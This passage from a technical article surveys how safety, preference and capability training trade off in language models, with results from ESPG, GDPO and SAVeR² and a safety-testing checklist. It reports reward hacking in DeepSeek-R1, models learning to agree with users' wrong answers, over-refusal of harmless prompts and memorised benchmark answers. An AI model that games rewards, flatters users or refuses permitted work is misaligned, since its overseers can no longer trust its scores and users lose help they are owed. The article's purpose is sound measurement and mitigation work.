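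Rewriting probably also made the examples more varied, which could account for part of the gain. It helped most on DirectRefusal, which repeats one piece of reasoning 1,000 times, and R1-ACT, which follows a fixed three-step structure. The exact sizes of the losses are also uncertain, because truncated or misread answers may explain some of the low scores. The tests allowed only 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 57.4% for an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size.

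The best result in the paper came from training low-rank adapters on the rewritten DirectRefusal data. The model responded safely to 98.7% of harmful prompts and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly more than before safety training. With the original data, the same adapter settings left the safety scores unchanged, so the training apparently had no effect and that run can't serve as a comparison. Adapters are still worth trying first because they take little compute to train.

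Teaching a model to refuse takes little data. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%. Teaching a model when not to refuse is harder. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Before safety training, s1.1-7B refused none of these prompts. After the full DirectRefusal training, it answered only 49.8% of them. After the full R1-ACT training, which includes reasoning about whether a request is harmful, it answered 81.2%. When trained on only ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, it answered 43.8%.

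Reinforcement learning can also make the safety stage gentler, because the model trains on its own answers. *SAVeR²* uses a short round of SFT to teach reasoning about safety, then selects prompts of moderate difficulty and trains on them with several verifiable rewards.

### Capability training last

When capability training comes last, it can weaken the model's alignment. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured unsafe rates, the share of responses to harmful requests that give real help with the harm. They first tested Qwen3 models with the thinking mode off and on. Thinking raised the unsafe rate of final answers from 47.1% to 52.8% at 0.6 billion parameters, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, and from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion. The rise at 8 billion, from 18.3% to 20.0%, was not statistically significant. When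 the judge also counted help that appeared only in the visible reasoning, the increases were 5 to 13 percentage points. Both modes use the same weights, so forgetting can't explain the difference, and a developer has to test every mode that users will have.

The released checkpoints of Olmo 3 show how safety changes between stages. On AILuminate, a set of harmful prompts, the chat version had an unsafe rate of 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% after DPO and reinforcement learning. For the reasoning version, the rates were 13.8% and 15.3%. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both. A round of preference training aimed at general quality can evidently make a model less safe, even though preference training is often called alignment.

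Reasoning models can be safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The three safest, two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and a thinking version of Qwen3-Next, were all reasoning models. However, the paper warns that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety.

Latif and colleagues also tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small model specialised in reasoning. Their method, ESPG, makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy's answers to 30 prompts, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. A further term pulls the weights back towards their starting values:

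$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, \hat{g}_t - \alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{start}})$$

Here ĝ is the direction estimated from the copies' scores, α is the step size and λ is the strength of the pull. Half of the prompts are harmful and half are harmless. On harmful prompts, three quarters of the reward depends on a safe answer and one quarter on safe reasoning. On harmless prompts, the reward depends on helpfulness, and a missing answer always gets zero reward. During training, a safety instruction in the prompt helps the model produce enough safe answers to learn from. The researchers removed this instruction for the test.

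| Model | Unsafe rate (%) | Accuracy on 200 maths problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4 | 93.0 |
| After ESPG | 9.9 | 92.5 |
| After ESPG without the pull towards the start | 13.8 | 91.5 |
| After GRPO | 15.2 | 88.0 |

ESPG removed about a third of the unsafe responses and solved one fewer maths problem. Comparing it with the version without the pull supports the advice from the simple repairs to keep the weights near their starting point. The GRPO run used different data and a different number of samples, so its poor result is weak evidence about GRPO in general. ESPG was trained only once, and the same AI model was the judge in both training and testing. There was also no test for over-refusal, so a model that had simply learned to refuse more would look equally good in the table.

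Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found in *Selective Generalization* that mixing a few safety examples into the capability data, the obvious precaution, was not enough to keep a model aligned. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, as a stand-in for any training data whose effects should stay within one subject. They wanted the model to learn this task without becoming misaligned on other subjects. Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers slightly lowered alignment on those other subjects. Giving the examples more weight raised alignment, but the model then learned the medical task less well.

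The better trade-offs came from using the alignment data differently, either in DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers or in a KL penalty on the alignment prompts. A reader of the post was surprised that the KL penalty did better than extra training on the alignment examples, because the two should act much alike if the starting model had written the examples. If the examples came from elsewhere, training on them would have made the model imitate unfamiliar text, as in the experiments with DirectRefusal, and the KL penalty would avoid that.

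The alignment data also has to resemble the behaviour it protects. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems in which any answer the user proposed was correct. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too, even about capital cities and medicine. Only examples of correcting users on divisor problems stopped it from agreeing with wrong answers to those problems. Results varied widely between the six training runs, so the experiment's ranking of methods is uncertain.

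### Training for both aims at once

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, explain why a model forgets when SFT and DPO run one after the other. In the second stage, nothing in the objective measures how well the model still does on the first, and DPO's limit on movement covers only the preference prompts. What the developer wants is a low value of both losses together:

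$$\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of each aim. Fernando and colleagues prove that for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT stays a fixed distance from the best value of this sum, however long both stages run. A model with a single parameter *w* shows why. Suppose the DPO loss is (*w* − 1)² and the SFT loss is (*w* + 1)². Any long SFT stage ends at *w* = −1, where the losses are 4 and 0 and their average is 2. The average is only 1 at *w* = 0, where both losses are 1, but training in sequence moves past that point.

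The direct solution is to compute both losses at every step, which took up to 58% longer than sequential training on Llama-3-8B. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that need less computation. At each step, ALRIGHT makes a DPO update with probability λ and an SFT update otherwise, so the average update follows the combined objective. They prove that the gap between this objective and its best value shrinks towards zero as training continues. MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is above its minimum, multiplies the DPO gap by λ and the SFT gap by 1 − λ, and updates on the loss with the larger result. If λ is 0.5 and the DPO loss is 0.4 above its minimum while the SFT loss is 0.1 above, the next update is for DPO.

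Both methods took about as long as sequential training. MAXRIGHT also needs a separate run for each aim to estimate its lowest loss, though the developer can reuse those estimates. It can save computation by comparing the losses only every few steps, but with 1,000 steps between comparisons, training swung back and forth between the two aims.

Each cell in the table gives the MMLU score, then the rate at which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to reference answers from the preference dataset. For sequential training, the columns show different splits of the training time.

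| Method | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 / 57.2 | 72.8 / 65.6 | 72.7 / 59.4 |
| Both losses at every step | 73.5 / 81.9 | 73.4 / 84.2 | 72.3 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 88.3 | 72.7 / 85.8 | 75.5 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 86.6 | 73.4 / 86.1 | 74.2 / 83.8 |

The joint methods raised the win rate by 19 to 31 points, which is too much to be chance. The differences on MMLU are under 3 points and show no clear trend with λ, so they might not reappear in a repeated run. ALRIGHT is the easier of the two to adopt because it needs no extra runs.

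Joint training requires the data for both stages, and a developer who starts from somebody else's finished model rarely has it. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys other ways to protect earlier learning. Penalising changes to important weights works without stored data. Adding new modules and freezing the old weights protects earlier skills best, but makes the model slightly slower to run.

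### How much SFT to do before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can repair some damage from SFT, depending on when it starts. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training. To see whether the skill transferred, the researchers also tested the models with those cards worth 11, 12 and 13.

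Accuracy on the changed game peaked early in SFT and then declined, while accuracy on the original game kept rising. Jin and colleagues started PPO from different checkpoints of a Llama model and found that it restored the lost ability only from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40 to 80% of the original problems. Outside this range, almost all attempts failed or almost all succeeded, so the algorithm had too little contrast to learn from. Even within this range, reinforcement learning rarely beat the best early SFT checkpoint.

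The same pattern appeared when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on general reasoning data and then applied reinforcement learning on maths. These are scores on tests outside the training domain:

| Benchmark | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 | 0.02 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 0.76 |
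| Average of all six | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 | 0.85 |

The average overstates the recovery. Instruction-following hardly improved, and part of the average gain came from MMLU-Pro, where the scores are consistent with a sample of only 70 questions and the rise amounts to four more correct answers. The 3-billion-parameter version recovered 36% of the drop in its average score. Saving early SFT checkpoints and testing them on other skills would have avoided the loss.

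### Preference training first

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts preference training before the capability stages, whereas DeepSeek-R1 added preference rewards at the end. The NVIDIA team fine-tuned Qwen3 base models, applied RLHF, and then ran separate rounds of reinforcement learning on instruction-following, maths, code and software engineering. They report that RLHF improved reasoning as well as style, because it made answers less wordy, and that later rounds rarely lowered scores from earlier ones.

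| Benchmark | 8B model after SFT | After all the reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat quality, judged by AI) | 70.0 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 71.1 |
| MMLU | 83.0 | 83.7 |

Chat quality ended 18 points above its SFT level even though four rounds of other training had followed RLHF, so most of what the model learned from RLHF must have lasted. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting, which agrees with *Retaining by Doing*. Running the rounds in sequence also has a practical advantage, since each round can have its own settings and the fast maths checks don't have to wait for slow code tests.

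We can't tell from the final scores how the same rounds would have worked in another order. None of the main benchmarks tests refusals, and a model can keep its chat quality while becoming less safe, as Olmo 3 did between SFT and the end of training. Doing preference training first is a good default for style and instruction-following, but safety needs to be tested separately after every later round.

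Developers who train their own base model can start earlier still. *Alignment Pretraining* added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, where they made up about 1% of the tokens. In two-option questions about matters such as deception and avoiding shutdown, the model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. After both models went through the same SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 9% and 34%. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit. A model that starts better behaved should need less alignment training later, though these questions don't measure refusal of harmful requests.

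### A checklist for a second stage

1. Save the checkpoint from before the stage and test its safety. Use plain harmful requests, reworded ones and jailbreaks, in every mode that users will have and without any safety instruction that they won't have. Rewording matters because one small Qwen model complied with 13.1% of harmful requests as written and 91.5% in the most effective of the styles that Latif and colleagues tried.

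2. Sample several responses per prompt and judge the reasoning and the final answer separately. Count missing answers separately as well. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts, and counting the rest as safe would have lowered its unsafe rate from 18.3% to 11.7%.

3. Run XSTest or a similar over-refusal test on the same checkpoints, along with the capability benchmarks.

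4. Set the tolerances before training. There is no standard figure, but a 3-point rise in the unsafe rate and a 5-point rise in over-refusal are reasonable starting values. A model with an unsafe rate of 3% needs a tighter limit, because 3 more points would double it.

5. Use enough prompts to apply the limit. If 4% of prompts become unsafe and 2.5% become safe, the rise is 1.5 points. With 1,000 prompts the 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8 points, which passes a 3-point limit. With 200 prompts it reaches 4.5 points and fails.

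6. Test checkpoints during the run. Stop when two in a row exceed a limit, and return to the last one that met it.

7. If that checkpoint is capable enough, release it without further alignment training, since a final safety stage has its own cost. If it isn't, first try averaging the weights of the more capable checkpoint with those from before the stage.

8. Add a final alignment stage only if averaging fails. Start with a few dozen examples in the model's own words, include harmless requests that look dangerous, and train adapters or hold the weights near their starting values. Then repeat all the tests, including the capability benchmarks.

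## Adding a capability term to the reward

The repairs so far either limit what preference training does to the model or train the model again afterwards. Both leave the reward unchanged, so if people like confident wrong answers, the next round of preference training will teach the model to give them again. A developer can avoid this by also rewarding ability during preference training. (PPO-ptx, the replay method among the simple repairs, adds a term to the training objective too, but that term scores old text instead of the model's own answers.)

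### Why the reward must score single answers

A developer cannot protect a benchmark score by adding it to the reward, because the score describes the whole model, and reinforcement learning needs rewards that differ between answers to determine which ones to make more probable. Suppose the model samples eight answers to a prompt while its MMLU score is 68%. Each answer's reward rises by the same 0.68. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the extra 0.68 cancels out.

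Running the benchmark before and after every update wouldn't solve the problem. One update may draw on hundreds of answers, and they would all be rewarded or penalised equally for the change in score. The model would also be training on the test, so the test could no longer show how well the model handles new questions.

Developers check each answer to a separate set of training questions that exercise the same skill as the benchmark. If GSM8K scores fell, the training questions could be other arithmetic word problems, with a verifiable reward for the final answer.

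Some skills have no single correct answer to compare with. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, score such answers with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is

$$r_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

Here *g* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. With criteria worth 9, 5 and −4, an answer that meets only the first and commits the fault scores (9 − 4)/14, or 0.36. A rubric score is less reliable than an exact check because it depends on the grader's judgement.

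Credit can also go to parts of an answer. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a model to score each step of a maths solution. The target score is the step's own correctness score plus a bonus if the finished solution is right, averaged over several ways of completing the solution. The bonus is smaller for steps further from the end. If it shrinks by a tenth per step, it is 1 for the last step and 0.59 for a step five places earlier.

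### Three ways to combine the rewards

In a weighted sum, every answer earns a preference score and a correctness score:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{pref}}(x,y) + \lambda\, r_{\text{correct}}(x,y)$$

The reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the total like any other reward. The weight λ sets how many reward-model points a correct answer is worth. At λ = 2, a correct answer beats a wrong one unless the reward model prefers the wrong one by more than 2 points. This design needs prompts that suit both scores, such as a maths question from somebody who also wants a clear explanation.

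Most requests to an assistant have no correct answer to check, so a developer can instead mix two kinds of prompt and give each its own reward:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{correct}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is checkable} \\ r_{\text{pref}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a share *m* of the prompts is checkable, the average update to the weights is

$$g = m\, g_{\text{correct}} + (1-m)\, g_{\text{pref}}$$

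where each *g* on the right is the average update from one kind of prompt. The balance now depends on *m* instead of λ. With GRPO, it also depends on difficulty. Suppose a batch has 16 maths prompts and 16 chat prompts, and in ten of the maths groups every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Those ten groups provide no training signal, so six maths prompts compete with 16 chat prompts, whose preference scores almost always differ. The developer can correct this by choosing maths prompts of moderate difficulty.

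With a constraint, the developer states how much ability the model must keep and lets training find the weight. The aim is to maximise the preference score subject to a floor *c* on accuracy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{pref}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{correct}}] \ge c$$

The standard way to solve this is to train on the weighted sum while adjusting λ, now called a multiplier, after every step:

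$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(c - \text{accuracy}_t)\bigr)$$

η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. If the floor is 80%, accuracy is 74% and η is 0.5, λ rises by 0.03 per step and reaches 1 after about 33 steps. If accuracy then rises to 82%, λ falls by 0.01 per step. According to Rezaei and colleagues, an earlier method, Safe RLHF, uses constrained optimisation to balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

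The multiplier needs only an overall accuracy, so a score for a whole set of questions is useful here. The questions should form a validation set, separate from the training questions and the final tests. Accuracy on a single training batch is too noisy. With 32 questions and 16 answers to each, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, an accuracy near 80% could have a standard error of up to 7 points, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

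A constraint also fails badly if the model cannot reach the floor. The multiplier then keeps rising until the preference score hardly affects training, so a developer should cap the multiplier and treat hitting the cap as a sign that the floor is too high.

### Putting two rewards on one scale

A weighted sum can still favour wrong answers because the two scores have different scales. Suppose the model gives four answers to a maths question. The reward model scores them 2, 1, −1 and −2, and only the last two are correct. With λ = 1, each correct answer gets 1 added to its score, so the totals are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so training makes both wrong answers more likely and both correct ones less likely.

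The standard deviation is about 1.6 for the preference scores and 0.5 for the correctness scores, so the preference scores count for about three times as much in the summed reward. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes training a model to turn symbolic music into programs, also warns that the rewards with the most variance can dominate the sum.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose standardising each reward within the group before adding:

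$$A = \frac{r_{\text{pref}} - \text{mean}(r_{\text{pref}})}{\text{std}(r_{\text{pref}})} + \lambda\, \frac{r_{\text{correct}} - \text{mean}(r_{\text{correct}})}{\text{std}(r_{\text{correct}})}$$

The preference scores become 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, and the correctness scores become −1, −1, 1 and 1. Their sums are about 0.26, −0.37, 0.37 and −0.26, so the better-liked correct answer comes first. GDPO then standardises the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. (These figures divide by the number of answers when computing the standard deviation, as *C-MORAL* (2026) does when it applies GDPO to designing molecules. Dividing by one less gives 0.23 and 0.32, in the same order.)

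Equal weights still reinforce the best-liked wrong answer, which gets a value of 0.26, and discourage the least-liked correct answer. In this example, λ has to exceed 1.26 before every correct answer becomes more likely and every wrong one less likely. The table compares this method with three others, with λ set to 1 throughout. Positive values make an answer more likely.

| Reward | Wrong, liked most | Wrong, liked | Correct, disliked | Correct, disliked most |
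|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then standardise | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Standardise each, then add | +0.26 | −0.37 | +0.37 | −0.26 |
| Squeeze preference into 0 to 1, add, then standardise | −0.57 | −1.29 | +1.29 | +0.57 |
| The same, but with preference counting only for correct answers | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.12 | +0.87 |

The third row passes each preference score through the logistic function, which converts score differences into probabilities, and gives 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. At λ = 1, no preference score can now exceed the reward for a correct answer, so correct answers always receive a higher total reward than incorrect ones. However, large differences in preference among well-liked answers nearly disappear.

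Standardising each reward can exaggerate small differences. Four preference scores of 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02 would have the same standardised values as 2, 1, −1 and −2. Differences as small as those in the first set may be only noise in the reward model, yet they would count as much as a strong preference. Adding a constant to the standard deviation before dividing reduces this effect, provided the constant is large compared with the noise.

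### When one reward is easier to earn

Liu and colleagues tested their method, GDPO, on tool calls, maths and programming. For tool calls, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO on the summed reward. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and the model never learned the format.

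The maths experiment has more in common with an alignment tax, because its two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, conflict. The models learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and their correctness fell at first. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. The rate clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

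The remedy was to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A short answer then earned the length reward only if it was also correct. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the averages cover AIME and four other maths benchmarks:

| Training | AIME accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Answers over the limit, average (%) |
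|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| GRPO on the sum | 50.2 | 68.3 | 0.9 |
| GDPO | 53.1 | 68.9 | 0.2 |
| GRPO on the sum, conditional length reward | 53.3 | 68.3 | 10.7 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7 | 70.3 | 4.9 |

With ordinary rewards, both methods lowered accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the tests. Making the length reward conditional removed that loss for GDPO while keeping most of the reduction in length. Lowering the weight on length also now steadily increased the share of long answers, as intended. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of 3 points is less than one problem.

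A length limit is also simpler than human preference. Both rewards here were 0 or 1, but a reward model's score can be negative, and a conditional reward can then rank a correct answer below wrong ones. In the four-answer example, the wrong answers would get 0 for preference and the correct ones −1 and −2. With λ = 1, the totals would be 0, 0, 0 and −1, with a correct answer last. Mapping the preference scores to the range from 0 to 1 first, as in the last row of the earlier table, avoids this.

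A conditional reward also helps on very hard questions. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all get the same correctness score, so an ordinary sum trains the model towards whichever wrong answer people like best. The conditional reward gives them all 0 and leaves the model unchanged.

### Evidence from mixed prompts

Kim and Seo tested separate rewards for different prompts in 2024, before verifiable rewards were common. They replaced the reward model with a formula. For open-ended requests, the formula multiplied the answer's length by scores for relevance and lack of repetition. For closed-ended questions, such as how many films a series has, it ignored length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. GPT-4 sorted the prompts into the two types, and the researchers agreed with about 83 of the 100 decisions they checked.

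The researchers trained a model on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval and its ROUGE-L score on Super-NaturalInstructions. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of a response matches a reference answer.

| Reward | Win rate (%) | Super-NaturalInstructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| StarlingRM-34B, a preference reward model | 44.0 | 17.3 |
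| Formula for open-ended requests, used on every prompt | 41.5 | 22.6 |
| Separate formulas, prompts sorted at random | 34.8 | 28.4 |
| Separate formulas, prompts sorted by GPT-4 | 37.2 | 34.9 |

Using the right reward formula for each type of prompt removed the whole tax and kept 77% of the gain in win rate. Sorting the prompts at random recovered almost half of the lost score, so part of the benefit came from rewarding reference-like answers on some prompts, and the rest came from matching the reward to the prompt.

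The results probably overstate how much ability the method saved. Many tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions have short answers, and a correct but long answer can score poorly on ROUGE-L. A reward for length would therefore lower the score without harming any skill, and a reward for similarity to reference answers would raise it. The experiment is better evidence that separate rewards preserve short, direct answers where users want them.

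*DeepSeek-R1* used mixed prompts on a much larger scale in its last stage of reinforcement learning. Answers to maths, code and logic prompts got rule-based rewards for correctness and format. Answers to general prompts got a score from either a helpfulness or a safety reward model, plus a format reward. The team also added the share of words in the target language to both kinds of reward, so the stage combined mixed prompts with a weighted sum of rewards.

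The team tried to keep the preference rewards from damaging reasoning. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model also scored the reasoning before it. To train the helpfulness model, the team had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, in random order. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in quality, chosen so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. They trained the safety model on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe.

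The team added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps (24%). Longer training on the helpfulness reward had led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces declined. Evidently, verifiable rewards on the reasoning prompts don't make it safe to train on a preference reward indefinitely.

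Over the whole stage, scores rose on 17 of 20 benchmarks. ArenaHard, which measures chat quality, went from 75.6 to 92.3, and MATH-500 from 95.4% to 97.3%. Two of the three losses were only 0.2 points, and the third was the fall on Chinese factual questions. This is a good result for a stage that includes preference training. But the paper doesn't give scores for step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began, so the first 1,300 steps may have raised reasoning scores and the last 400 lowered them by a smaller amount.

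### Protecting reasoning at each update

Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², trains on a mix of harmful prompts, reasoning problems and harmless prompts that look dangerous, with a constraint on every update. An AI grader scores responses to harmful prompts on whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether any part of the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The reward is a weighted sum of these four scores, with each weight set to 1 by default.

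At each step, the method computes one update *s* that would improve safety and another, *r*, that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of *s* that points against *r*:

$$\tilde s = s - \frac{\min(0,\; s \cdot r)}{\|r\|^2}\, r$$

The dot product *s* · *r* is negative when a small step along *s* would make reasoning worse. For example, suppose a model has two weights, with *r* = (1, 0) and *s* = (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product is −0.6, so the correction removes the part of *s* that opposes *r*, which leaves (0, 0.8). This corrected update is 80% as long as the original safety update and no longer lowers the first weight. The training step then follows the corrected safety update plus a multiple of *r*. Unlike a multiplier, the correction takes effect immediately and needs no floor.

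The correction guarantees no capability loss only for very small steps. For the larger steps used in practice, the researchers prove an upper limit on the tax that grows with the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate over the same number of steps therefore cuts the limit to a quarter, if the updates are otherwise the same size. The guarantee also covers only the skills in the reasoning prompts.

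The method may also weaken the protection through its choice of reasoning problems. To preserve more of the safety update, it keeps only the problems that conflict least with that update, but the ones it drops may be those where safety training does the most harm.

These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. StrongReject and WildJailbreak contain harmful requests, and higher scores are safer.

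| Version | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | MATH-500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 50.2 | 53.2 | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| No reasoning prompts | 98.3 | 99.2 | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| Reasoning prompts, no correction | 98.9 | 97.2 | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| Full method | 99.6 | 98.4 | 93.1 | 33.7 |

Safety improved greatly in every version, so the reasoning prompts did not interfere with it. The full method recovered the loss on MATH-500, but the programming score remained 6 points below its starting level. The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems. If so, the drop was ten problems and the correction gained only two. The paper's claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax is therefore too strong, though the average across five general benchmarks fell by only 0.7 points. The averages for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models rose slightly.

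Harmless prompts also needed their own reward. Without harmless prompts in its safety training, the model refused 47.7% of harmless requests on three over-refusal tests, up from 4.7% before the training. Adding them, with rewards for recognising that a request is harmless and answering it well, lowered the rate to 22.3%, but the average safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1. A capability reward for maths evidently doesn't prevent over-refusal, because over-refusal happens on different prompts.

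### Choosing the weight

Published methods give little guidance on how to set λ. *DeepSeek-R1* gave accuracy and format rewards equal weight when training R1-Zero, and SAVeR² uses 1 by default. A weight of 1 is a reasonable starting point only if the rewards have similar scales, so a developer should first standardise them or squeeze them into a common range.

The developer then trains the same model with several weights on the capability term, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and plots each run's alignment against its ability. The developer can keep the run with the best alignment among those that lose no more ability than the tolerance allows. The developer should use validation questions to make this choice, because picking the best of many runs on the final tests would make the chosen model look better than it is.

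Sweeps are expensive because each weight needs a full training run. Training DeepSeek-R1 took 41,000 GPU hours, or about $82,000 at the paper's assumed price of $2 per hour. Testing five weights would cost up to $410,000, or $1.23 million with three random seeds for each. If three skills had separate weights, testing every combination of five values for each would take 125 runs.

A developer can avoid most of this repeated training by starting every run from the checkpoint just before the preference rewards begin. In DeepSeek-R1's last stage, that would mean repeating 400 steps instead of 1,700. A sweep on a smaller model can also narrow the range of weights to try, though the best weight may differ on the large model. With a multiplier, the developer chooses a floor instead of sweeping over λ. A floor is easier to justify because the developer can set it from the capability loss they will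 tolerate, but a few trial runs are still needed to set how fast the multiplier adjusts.

### What a fixed weight can't do

A fixed λ doesn't guarantee a minimum level of ability, and its effect changes during training. If the spread of preference scores within a group falls from 1.6 to 0.4 as the answers become more alike, the same λ makes correctness count four times as much relative to preference as before. Standardising each reward prevents this drift but still doesn't guarantee a minimum.

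Some balances are also unreachable with any fixed weight. Suppose training can produce three policies, which score 10 for preference and 0 for ability, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4. With equal weights, the two extreme policies average 5 and the balanced one averages 4. Unequal weights raise the average of one extreme further and leave the balanced policy at 4. Maximising preference with a floor of 4 on ability would select the balanced policy. Enforcing the floor with a multiplier may not settle on that policy, though, because each step still optimises a weighted sum, so training may swing between the extremes.

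A fixed weight also gives every user the same balance. Shen and colleagues argue against this and propose MAHALO, which lets the developer change the balance after training. The model has one shared body and a separate output layer, or head, for each aim. Every head turns the body's internal state into a score for each possible next token. During training, each preference pair goes to the head for its aim, and the total loss is a weighted sum of the heads' DPO losses:

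$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO},\,i}$$

When the model answers, it combines the heads' token scores *z* with weights *w* that the developer or user can choose each time:

$$\pi(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\, z_i\Bigr)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the maths head scores them 2 and 0 while the helpfulness head scores them 0 and 1. With equal weights, the combined scores are 1 and 0.5, and the first token has a 62% chance. Changing the weights to 0.8 for maths and 0.2 for helpfulness raises that to 80%.

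The researchers tried this on maths, human values such as helpfulness, and tutoring conversations. They report that changing the weights shifted the model's behaviour smoothly towards the chosen aim and left other measures stable. In their experiments, checkable skills gained most from searching over possible next steps while the model answered, and subjective qualities gained more from training on several aims.

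Each extra head adds far fewer parameters than a second model would, about 0.5 billion if the model's internal state has 4,096 numbers and its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. But the heads share everything below the output layer, and training still uses the fixed weights α there. If preference training damages arithmetic in these shared layers, giving the maths head more weight when the model answers may not restore it.

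## When the benchmark in the reward misleads

A benchmark score is good evidence of a skill only while nothing else is pushing the score up. Once the benchmark, or questions very like it, become part of the reward, training will raise the score in whatever way is easiest, whether or not the model gains the skill. The alignment tax could then disappear from a developer's results even though the model still lacks the ability.

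### Leaked test questions

Memorising answers is often the easiest way to raise a benchmark score. If the training questions include the test questions or close copies of them, the model can recall answers instead of working them out. The test questions can also leak into pre-training, before anyone has chosen a reward. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for such leaks by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6% without seeing the whole question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, LiveMathBench, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

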